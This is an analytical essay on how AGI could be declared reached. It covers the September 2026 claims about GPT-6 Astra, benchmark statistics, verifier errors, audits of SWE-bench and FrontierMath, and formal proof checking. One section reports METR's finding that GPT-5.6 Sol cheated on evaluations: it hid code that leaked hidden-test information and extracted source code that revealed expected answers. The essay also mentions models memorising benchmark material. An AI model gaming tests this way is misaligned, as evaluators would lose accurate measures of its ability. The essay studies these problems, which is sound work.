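# Criteria for declaring artificial general intelligence reached, and whether their thresholds can be justified

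## What does it mean to declare AGI reached?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. People who use the term agree on that much, but disagree about which human abilities count, how well a system has to perform, and whether it must learn new things for itself or can rely on what it already knows. The disagreement was mostly academic until AI companies adopted AGI as a goal. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both spoke of AGI as having arrived.

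One way to settle claims that AGI has been reached would be to fix a test in advance and declare AGI reached when a system passes it. Anyone could then check the result. But such a test has several parts, and each can go wrong separately.

### The history of the term

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud. In a 1997 paper, he used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the 2026 paper, independently coined the term in 2001. He suggested it for a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited with Cassio Pennachin, published in 2007. The book describes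 AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built.

These two descriptions do not cover the same systems. A slow, modest learner with some understanding of how it works could meet the 2007 description but fail Gubrud's by falling far short of the human brain in speed and complexity. Neither description includes a number or a test.

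The term AGI began with a small community that wanted to build thinking machines when most of the field thought the idea eccentric. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that its meaning has since shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. How broad a system's abilities are is separate from how strong they are. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in Agüera y Arcas's view, already general. He and Peter Norvig therefore argued in 2023 that AGI was here. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, because it would learn better than people do from far less. The two men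 disagree about what a benchmark score would have to show, so no score would resolve their dispute.

### Definition, operationalisation, threshold, declaration

People who debate whether AGI has been reached tend to confuse four things, which are easier to distinguish in the case of a fever. The *definition* of a fever is a temperature that the body itself has raised above normal, usually in response to infection. The *operationalisation* is a measurable substitute for the definition, such as the reading of a thermometer under the tongue. The *threshold* is the reading at which a patient counts as having a fever, commonly 38 degrees Celsius. The *declaration* is the doctor telling the patient that she has a fever.

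Doctors can agree on what a fever is and still disagree about whether the threshold should be 38.0 or 37.8°C. An accurate thermometer can give a useless reading if the patient has just drunk hot tea. A doctor can also declare a fever without using a thermometer, and he may well be right, but nobody can check how he reached that conclusion.

Burnell and colleagues treat the reference point for AGI, its measurement and the possible thresholds separately. Their reference point is the full range of human cognitive capabilities. To measure this, they divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory and reasoning, and propose giving AI systems and a sample of adults the same tasks. They then consider possible thresholds, such as scoring above the sample's median or at its 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Even at the 99th percentile they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions,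 so they offer no rule for declaring AGI reached.

An older approach is to skip the definition. In 1950, Alan Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked instead whether a judge could tell a machine's conversation from a person's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praises this approach in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he calls Turing's test an operational definition of intelligence. If "AGI" means "whatever passes the test", the test cannot be wrong, but a pass doesn't justify any conclusion about what the system can do outside the test. Most people who want a criterion for AGI want to infer from the result that the system could cope with work nobody has tried it on. They are treating the result as evidence of a wider ability, and that evidence could be misleading.

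A criterion for declaring AGI has to be a sufficient condition for AGI, or nearly so, but it need not be a necessary one. A condition is sufficient for something if the thing holds whenever the condition does, and necessary if the thing never holds without it. A thermometer reading above 38 degrees is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fever, because hot tea can produce the reading in a healthy patient and iced water can hide a real fever. If a criterion is far from sufficient, people will declare AGI reached for systems that lack it. People also tend to treat a failed test as proof that AGI is absent, which is sound only if passing the test is necessary for AGI.

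### A criterion in schematic form

Suppose that a verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an output is correct, accepts *A* of the *N* outputs that the testers count, and that the system has made *d* novel discoveries. The criterion then reads:

**Declare AGI reached when *A* / *N* > 0.95 and *d* ≥ *n*.**

This criterion is schematic, and no known author has proposed exactly this pair of conditions. It is worth examining because it requires both reliability and originality, and a critic of a criterion that required only one would probably ask for the other.

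Requiring both conditions makes the criterion stricter than either condition alone, which lowers the risk of declaring AGI falsely but raises the risk of missing it. Most people never discover anything new to science, and nobody doubts that their intelligence is general because of that, so *d* ≥ *n* can hardly be necessary for general intelligence of the human kind. A defender can fairly answer that the criterion is only meant to be sufficient, but nobody can assess that answer until the formula's blanks, of which there are at least five, have values.

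Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on which tasks are chosen. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) compiles the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched on 3 September 2026. They include 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. Astra was therefore above the 95 per cent line on mathematics and well below it on the other three. The average of the four with equal weights is about 68 per cent, but there is little reason beyond convenience to weight them equally. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored below the line with one harness (the software around the model),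 at 62.7 per cent, and above it with another, at 99.9 per cent.

The verifier also has to be specified. It might be a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment, a human judge or a second AI model, and these let through different kinds of error. A proof checker will reject a gap in a derivation that a tired referee would miss, but it can't judge whether an essay is fair or a diagnosis wise.

The pass rate also depends on whether the denominator, *N*, counts every task or only those the system answers. Suppose a system receives 1,000 tasks, declines 400 and answers 600, and the verifier accepts 580 of its answers. Its pass rate is about 97 per cent if *N* counts only answered tasks, which meets the criterion, but 58 per cent if *N* counts every task, which does not.

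The discovery condition leaves open to whom a result must be new. A schoolchild who notices that the sums of consecutive odd numbers, starting from one, are always squares has found something new to her. If the result must be new to everyone, somebody has to search the literature and certify it, and the date of the discovery depends on who does so. Inc. Russia reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had prepared with the company's model Claude. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, but the Clay Mathematics Institute,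 which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved. Depending on whose judgement counts, *d* could have gone up by one on 20 November, on 27 November, or not at all. It is also unclear whose *d* this would be, since Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together.

The remaining term, *n*, is the number of discoveries required, and a bare count treats them all alike. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a steady stream of solved conjectures in combinatorics from the same month, some of them by a 16-year-old who ran her own AI pipeline on a laptop. If each of these counts as one discovery and solving the Riemann hypothesis does too, *n* mostly measures how finely the problems are divided.

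### The declarations of September 2026

The best-known declarations to date did not rest on a criterion of this form, or apparently on any criterion. At the press briefing for the launch of Astra on 3 September, Brockman conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". These quotes come from a report in *The New Stack*, which is quoted at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman also imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI came into being. His answer, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), was that "it might be about this model".

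Journalists pressed him on whether this was official. He replied that the term no longer served as a contractual trigger, as it had in an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Swiss newspaper Blick, in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, reports that he also said AGI is not a sharp threshold that can be measured mathematically. Asked directly for his own opinion, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." The AGI Society links the statement of his own opinion to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript does not contain it. The Israeli news site ynet, in *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, places it at the briefing.

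OpenAI itself was more reserved than its president. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, although its Charter has long defined the term by economically valuable work. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman comes closest to his own definition when he describes a system that can learn from its user and adapt to that user's needs. He also says that "we're into the AGI era now", and shortly afterwards that the previous model, Astra or the next one is "going to cross most people's AGI threshold". These statements are hard to reconcile, because the second allows that the threshold may not have been crossed yet. The second is also a prediction about opinion, which could come true without any change in what the systems can do.

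Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter. He wrote on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team" (reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on their way. Brockman replied the same day that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. If AGI had already arrived then, Astra cannot have brought it in September, unless the meaning of the term had changed in between.

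Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman and Huang both had a commercial interest in what they said, which is a reason for caution but does not make their statements false. The more serious problem is that no observation could count against the statements. A claim that covers the last model, this one and the next, without specifying a measure, is compatible with any test result Astra might obtain.

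### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, the research association behind the field's conference and journal, published its evaluation on 10 September. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or an evidentiary threshold. It then supplied all three and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain from its design; Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which concerns the jobs people do for pay.

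The evidence was patchy. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. It judged that Astra's scores were evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on others. It also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had only formalised and checked it. Under the schematic criterion, the discovery would therefore be credited to the internal model rather than to Astra, the system Brockman and Huang were talking about.

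Anyone using a table of many tests must still set a threshold for how many a system has to pass. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage are unusual in having named a figure. They proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks in his response to Huang. The Society set no figure and stated that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

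Critics of the declarations have a similar problem. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement against which to judge it. But the lack of a standard is a reason to withhold judgment, not to conclude that Astra falls short. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales assumed that AGI means matching all human cognitive capabilities, and predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One may reject his definition, but a test could at least refute his prediction.

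### Developments since October 2026

Neither Brockman nor Huang appears to have withdrawn his statement, though the model they were discussing is no longer OpenAI's newest. By early December the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. At an Amazon conference on 1 December, Altman promised that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but he does not declare AGI in the account of his remarks in ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In a 27 November article about the approach of a technological "Singularity", VentureBeat wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but acknowledged that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

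Legg, the second person to coin the term, still treats AGI as something yet to arrive. Inc. Russia reported in late November that he had raised his probability of its arrival by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. He and Huang may agree about everything Astra can do and differ only on the point at which a system counts as AGI. In that case, further testing of the model would not resolve their disagreement.

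## What does a verification pass rate above 95 per cent establish?

A system meets the first half of the schematic criterion when the verifier accepts more than 95 per cent of its outputs. At best, this shows that the same system, run with the same harness, would usually produce correct outputs on further tasks from the same source. Even that conclusion depends on how many tasks there were, which of them the testers counted, how often the verifier was wrong and how many tries the system had. The pass rate also does not establish how much weight each kind of task deserves.

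### Sampling error

A system that passes 95 tasks out of 100 has an observed pass rate of 95 per cent. Its true rate, meaning the share it would pass over an unlimited supply of similar tasks, may be higher or lower, because another hundred tasks would have gone a little differently. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in, usually, 95 per cent of samples. (That 95 per cent is a convention about intervals and has nothing to do with the threshold in the criterion.)

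The textbook interval, known as the Wald interval, behaves badly near 100 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that its width shrinks to zero as the observed rate approaches 0 or 1, so that ten passes in ten tasks would seem to prove a true rate of exactly 100 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives it, for an observed rate p̂ on *n* tasks and z = 1.96, as:

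**[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)**

With 95 passes in 100 tasks, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, centred on 93.3 per cent. The method is fairly dependable even on small samples. In simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the share of Wilson intervals that contained the true value was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95 per cent. In the worst case, with 11 tasks and a true rate of 95 per cent, the share was 89 per cent.

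An observed pass rate of 95 per cent is therefore not enough to show that the true rate is above 95 per cent. A system whose true rate is exactly 95 per cent passes *n* independent tasks in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 tasks and 4.8 per cent for 59. Testers therefore need at least 59 passes without a failure to rule out a true rate of 95 per cent or less at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the system fails once, they need 93 tasks. If it keeps failing one task in 25, for an observed rate of 96 per cent, they need well over a thousand.

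Many of the most demanding benchmarks are much smaller than that. The current version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. Epoch AI has published two of them and scores models on the other 41. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41, which gives a Wilson interval of 87 to almost 100 per cent. Even a perfect score would not have established a true rate above 95 per cent, since a system with a true rate of 95 per cent would get all 41 right about one time in eight.

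All these figures assume that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. In the *Level-k* experiments, language models played games repeatedly, and the trials within one condition shared a prompt and a history. When the researchers resampled whole groups of related trials instead of single trials, the intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times as wide. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval four times as wide is equivalent to having a sixteenth as many independent trials. A benchmark built from many variants of a few problems has the same weakness, though the factor will differ.

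### Which tasks count

Leaving unanswered tasks out of the denominator raises the pass rate most for a system that rarely answers. If a system submits answers to 100 of 1,000 tasks and the verifier accepts 96, its pass rate is 96 per cent when calculated over submitted answers and 9.6 per cent when calculated over all tasks.

The 96 per cent measures how far a user can trust the answers the system gives. An engineer might well prefer a system that usually gives no answer to one that answers everything and is wrong a fifth of the time. The 9.6 per cent measures how much of the work the system can do. AGI is a matter of breadth, so a criterion for it needs the second figure, but a phrase like "95 per cent of outputs" most naturally describes the first.

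On FrontierMath, Epoch AI scores a missing answer as zero, just like a wrong one, so a model cannot raise its score by declining the hard problems. A model that has used 660,000 of its million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) must submit an answer in its next message.

A pass rate based on outputs can also mislead if the system can influence what it produces. A program that prints 960 correct sums and 40 failed attempts at open conjectures has a pass rate of 96 per cent. To prevent this, the testers have to fix the list of tasks beforehand and count every task in the denominator.

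### Errors by the verifier

A verifier can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The accepted outputs then consist of correct ones, which make up *p·s* of the total, and wrong ones, which make up (1 − *p*)·*f*:

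**observed pass rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f**

A system that is right only 90 per cent of the time can clear the 95 per cent threshold if the verifier accepts 99 per cent of correct outputs (*s* = 0.99) and 60 per cent of wrong ones (*f* = 0.60). Correct outputs contribute 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 to the observed pass rate and wrong ones contribute 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060, which gives a total of 95.1 per cent.

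Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for language models that grade other models' answers. They also show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when it is above. In their example, with *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.9, the two rates are equal at 75 per cent. For the verifier in the previous paragraph they are equal at 98.4 per cent, so it overstates the true rate for almost every system.

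If the testers know *s* and *f*, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

**p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)**

Here (0.951 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60) gives back 0.90. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a condition from an imperfect test.

Testers have to estimate *s* and *f* by having people label a sample of outputs, and the result is sensitive to errors in these estimates. If the false acceptance rate in the example were 0.50, the true success rate would be 92.0 per cent, and if it were 0.70, it would be 86.6 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected figure grows as 1/(*s* − *f*)², so the correction is least precise for poor verifiers, where it matters most. The correction also assumes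 that the verifier's error rates stay the same from one set of outputs to another. A stronger system may make more plausible mistakes, in which case a false acceptance rate measured on a weaker system's mistakes would be too low. According to the same paper, researchers routinely report raw judge scores without any correction.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured a false acceptance rate of 0.60 in an existing automatic judge. They had people label recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites as successes or failures, then compared the labels with the verdicts of automatic judges. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, running on GPT-4o, accepted 45 per cent of the failures in a set of 140 recordings and 60 per cent of the failures in a second set of 106.

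Their own judge accepted only 1 and 8 per cent of the failures, but it also rejected about a third of the runs that people had labelled as successes, so its *s* was roughly 0.68. By the formula, even a flawless agent would score only about 68 per cent with this judge. No system, however good, could therefore meet a criterion for AGI that requires a 95 per cent pass rate from such a verifier.

The choice of judge made a large difference to actual scores. On 593 WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave an agent built on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6 per cent, while the stricter judge gave it 71.0 per cent. The lower figure may well be too low, given how severe that judge was elsewhere. Human labels have problems too. When annotators saw the strict judge's reasoning, they reversed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The numbers alone don't show whether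 they had missed real errors the first time or were deferring to the machine.

### Repeated attempts

A system that solves a task half the time has a 96.9 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries, since 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969. If the testers count the task as passed when any try succeeds, this system clears the 95 per cent threshold. If they require all five tries to succeed, it scores 3.1 per cent.

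Counting the best of several tries is reasonable when someone can easily recognise the successful one. A mathematician with a proof checker loses little but computing time if the first four proofs fail, but a patient who receives five diagnoses, one of them correct, is worse off because it is harder to tell which one is correct.

Extra tries also give a weak verifier more chances to accept a wrong output. If a system never produces a correct output and the verifier accepts 60 per cent of wrong ones, the chance that it accepts at least one of five independent tries is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent.

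The assumption of independence matters here too. An average success rate of 50 per cent could mean that the system has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. In the second case, five tries leave the score at 50 per cent. Testers who publish only the best-of-five score hide this difference. They could reveal it by reporting the successes for each task separately.

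### Chains of steps

Most work consists of many steps, and a pass rate for single steps can look much better than the work that results. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure spoils the whole, then *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*:

| Success rate per step | 1 step | 14 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 95.0% | 48.8% | 7.7% |
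| 99 per cent | 99.0% | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| 99.9 per cent | 99.9% | 98.6% | 95.1% |

If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a 14-step job is more likely to fail than to succeed. For a 50-step job to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. The probabilities multiply in a similar way when later results in a store of knowledge depend on earlier ones.

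The table's success rates are too low for a system that notices its mistakes. Suppose a perfect check follows every step and the system gets one independent second try. A step then fails only when both tries fail, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and a job of 50 steps succeeds 88 per cent of the time instead of 7.7. Mistakes may also cluster in a few runs, leaving more of the others free of errors. A step-level pass rate of 95 per cent could therefore describe a system that rarely finishes a long job or one that usually does. Testers would have to measure whole jobs to tell which.

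### What audits of benchmarks found

Some of the best-documented verifier errors are in software engineering, because anyone can inspect the automated tests used as the verifier. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix the problem. The model cannot see the tests, and it passes if the tests for the fix succeed and the existing features still work. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of these problems reviewed by three experts each and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

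That review missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

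OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If no system could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most about 84 per cent, and only systems with it could reach a 95 per cent threshold.

Some models have been trained on test material, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not mention it. Given hints, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reproduced details of problems or their official solutions. A pass on a contaminated task is evidence of memory, even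 if the verifier works perfectly.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. Over eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and counted 249 as broken (34.1 per cent).

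Some tests were too strict, as before, but others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered thin coverage the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review in 4.1 per cent. The broken tasks must have added to the top score as well as limiting it. The leading model's pass rate of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones (or 56, by the agent review's count), whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

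Mathematics has had the same trouble, even though expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI once estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. On 12 June, it released a corrected version with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the 50 problems had errors. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

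Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed broadly the same. That makes sense if the faulty problems lowered every model's score by about the same number of points. Someone who only wanted to know which model was better at mathematics could have used the old scores without much harm. But a fixed threshold depends on the level of the score, so the correction could have moved a system across it without any change in the system's ability.

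### Three time horizons for one model

The problems in the benchmark audits were mostly faulty tests and answers, whereas the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, was mostly the model's behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) had expanded its task set in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

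METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as trying to do better by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

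METR scored these runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though both use the same model and the same runs. Counting cheating runs as successes amounts to using a verifier with a high false acceptance rate. Discarding them changes the denominator, and it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR's standard method is to count them as failures. This suits a test of whether the model does what its users ask, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

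Sol's standing among other models also depends on the choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that, by the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

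### Formal proof checkers

A defender of the criterion can accept all of this and propose a better verifier, which already exists in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. Its false acceptance rate is close to zero when the question is whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. The formula then reduces to *p·s*, which cannot exceed *p*, so the pass rate may understate the system's success but cannot overstate it.

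This is a strong reply, and it explains why so much recent AI mathematics comes with Lean code. But the kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, and someone has to write that statement. For example, the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum should be formalized as "there is a point *y* such that, for every point *x*, *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*)". If the translator reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", the statement becomes "for every *x* there is a *y* with *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*)", which is true of any function because *y* can be *x*. Lean will accept a one-line proof of this statement, even though it doesn't prove the theorem about maxima.

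Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tried to measure how often such errors escape notice. They assembled 2,183 pairs of ordinary-language and Lean statements, with labels marking the pairs whose meanings differed. Checking that the Lean version was well formed caught 41.2 per cent of the mismatches, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3 per cent. Their method, which tests what a statement implies and what implies it, caught 89.6 per cent while wrongly flagging 3.0 per cent of the faithful statements. The exact rates deserve some caution because this is a workshop paper and they built the benchmark themselves. A well-formed but false statement would also be noticed later, when nobody could prove it, so the mismatches most likely to escape notice are Lean statements that are true and provable but don't mean what the original says.

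Developers who use AI to translate mathematics into Lean treat this as a practical danger. The instructions to the model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe successful compilation as "necessary but not sufficient" and name wrong, vacuous or trivially true statements as the main way such translations fail. They forbid the model to weaken a hypothesis or prove an easier corollary instead of the real claim. In *AIProver* (2026), the model must match each clause of the original theorem to part of the Lean statement, then look for anything in the Lean version that is not in the original. Both precautions are sensible, but they rely on a language model to make the comparison, and that model has its own false acceptance rate.

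A valid proof may also fail to show what the testers wanted to learn about the system. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which is about translating Euclid's proofs into Lean, gives the example of a Book I proposition proved by symmetry, without any of Euclid's steps. Lean accepts the proof because its kernel treats all proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable. Testing whether the system could follow Euclid's argument would require comparing the two proofs by other means.

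The gap between statement and meaning matters more as the number of results grows. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enormous, but its final statement and the definitions it relies on are short enough for mathematicians to read and argue over. When a system produces hundreds of new theorems in a month, someone has to read hundreds of new statements just as carefully, and Lean will accept the proofs even if no one does.

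## Can success on a set of tasks show that a system is general?

Suppose the testers have solved every problem of measurement. They have unlimited tasks, they count all of them, and their verifier never errs. The system under test passes 99.5 per cent of familiar tasks, meaning tasks that resemble its training material, and 55 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If familiar tasks make up 90 per cent of the test, the overall pass rate is:

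**0.90 × 99.5 + 0.10 × 55 = 95.05 per cent**

The system meets the 95 per cent threshold. If only half the tasks were familiar, the same system would score 77.25 per cent and miss it. To pass, it needs about 89.9 per cent of the tasks to be familiar, so replacing two familiar tasks in every thousand with unfamiliar ones would make it fail.

Neither mix is wrong, and an office where nine requests in ten are routine could use the 90:10 figure to estimate how much of its work the system could do. People who ask whether a system is AGI, however, mostly want to know how it handles unfamiliar tasks, where it scores 55 per cent. The testers could stop routine work from hiding this weakness by reporting the two rates separately and requiring 95 per cent on each. But "unfamiliar" tasks range from an old puzzle with new numbers to a science that nobody has started yet, and the 55 per cent is itself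 an average over some mix of these.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A vocabulary test might give the same person the same score every week and still be a poor measure of reasoning.

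In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a benchmark is finite and specific, so it cannot stand for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" as a whole. Their main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks, both of which researchers had treated as measures of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots, a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They set AGI itself aside and examine claims of generality within a single ability, which they consider logically prior. Their argument still bears on AGI, because a collection of datasets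 is unlikely to represent all of cognition if a dataset cannot represent all of vision.

A finite sample can still support conclusions about a much larger population. A pollster can learn a good deal about 50 million voters from a thousand of them because she draws the thousand at random from a list. No such list of tasks exists for a "general" benchmark. Raji and colleagues' stronger objection is to how the tasks were chosen. They found collections that looked like "samples of convenience", which developers had built from whatever was available, without reference to any theory of the ability being tested. Adding more tasks chosen this way would make the score more precise, but it would still be unclear what the score measures.

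Later work suggests the habit is widespread. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. About 12 per cent took all their tasks from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27 per cent took some. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

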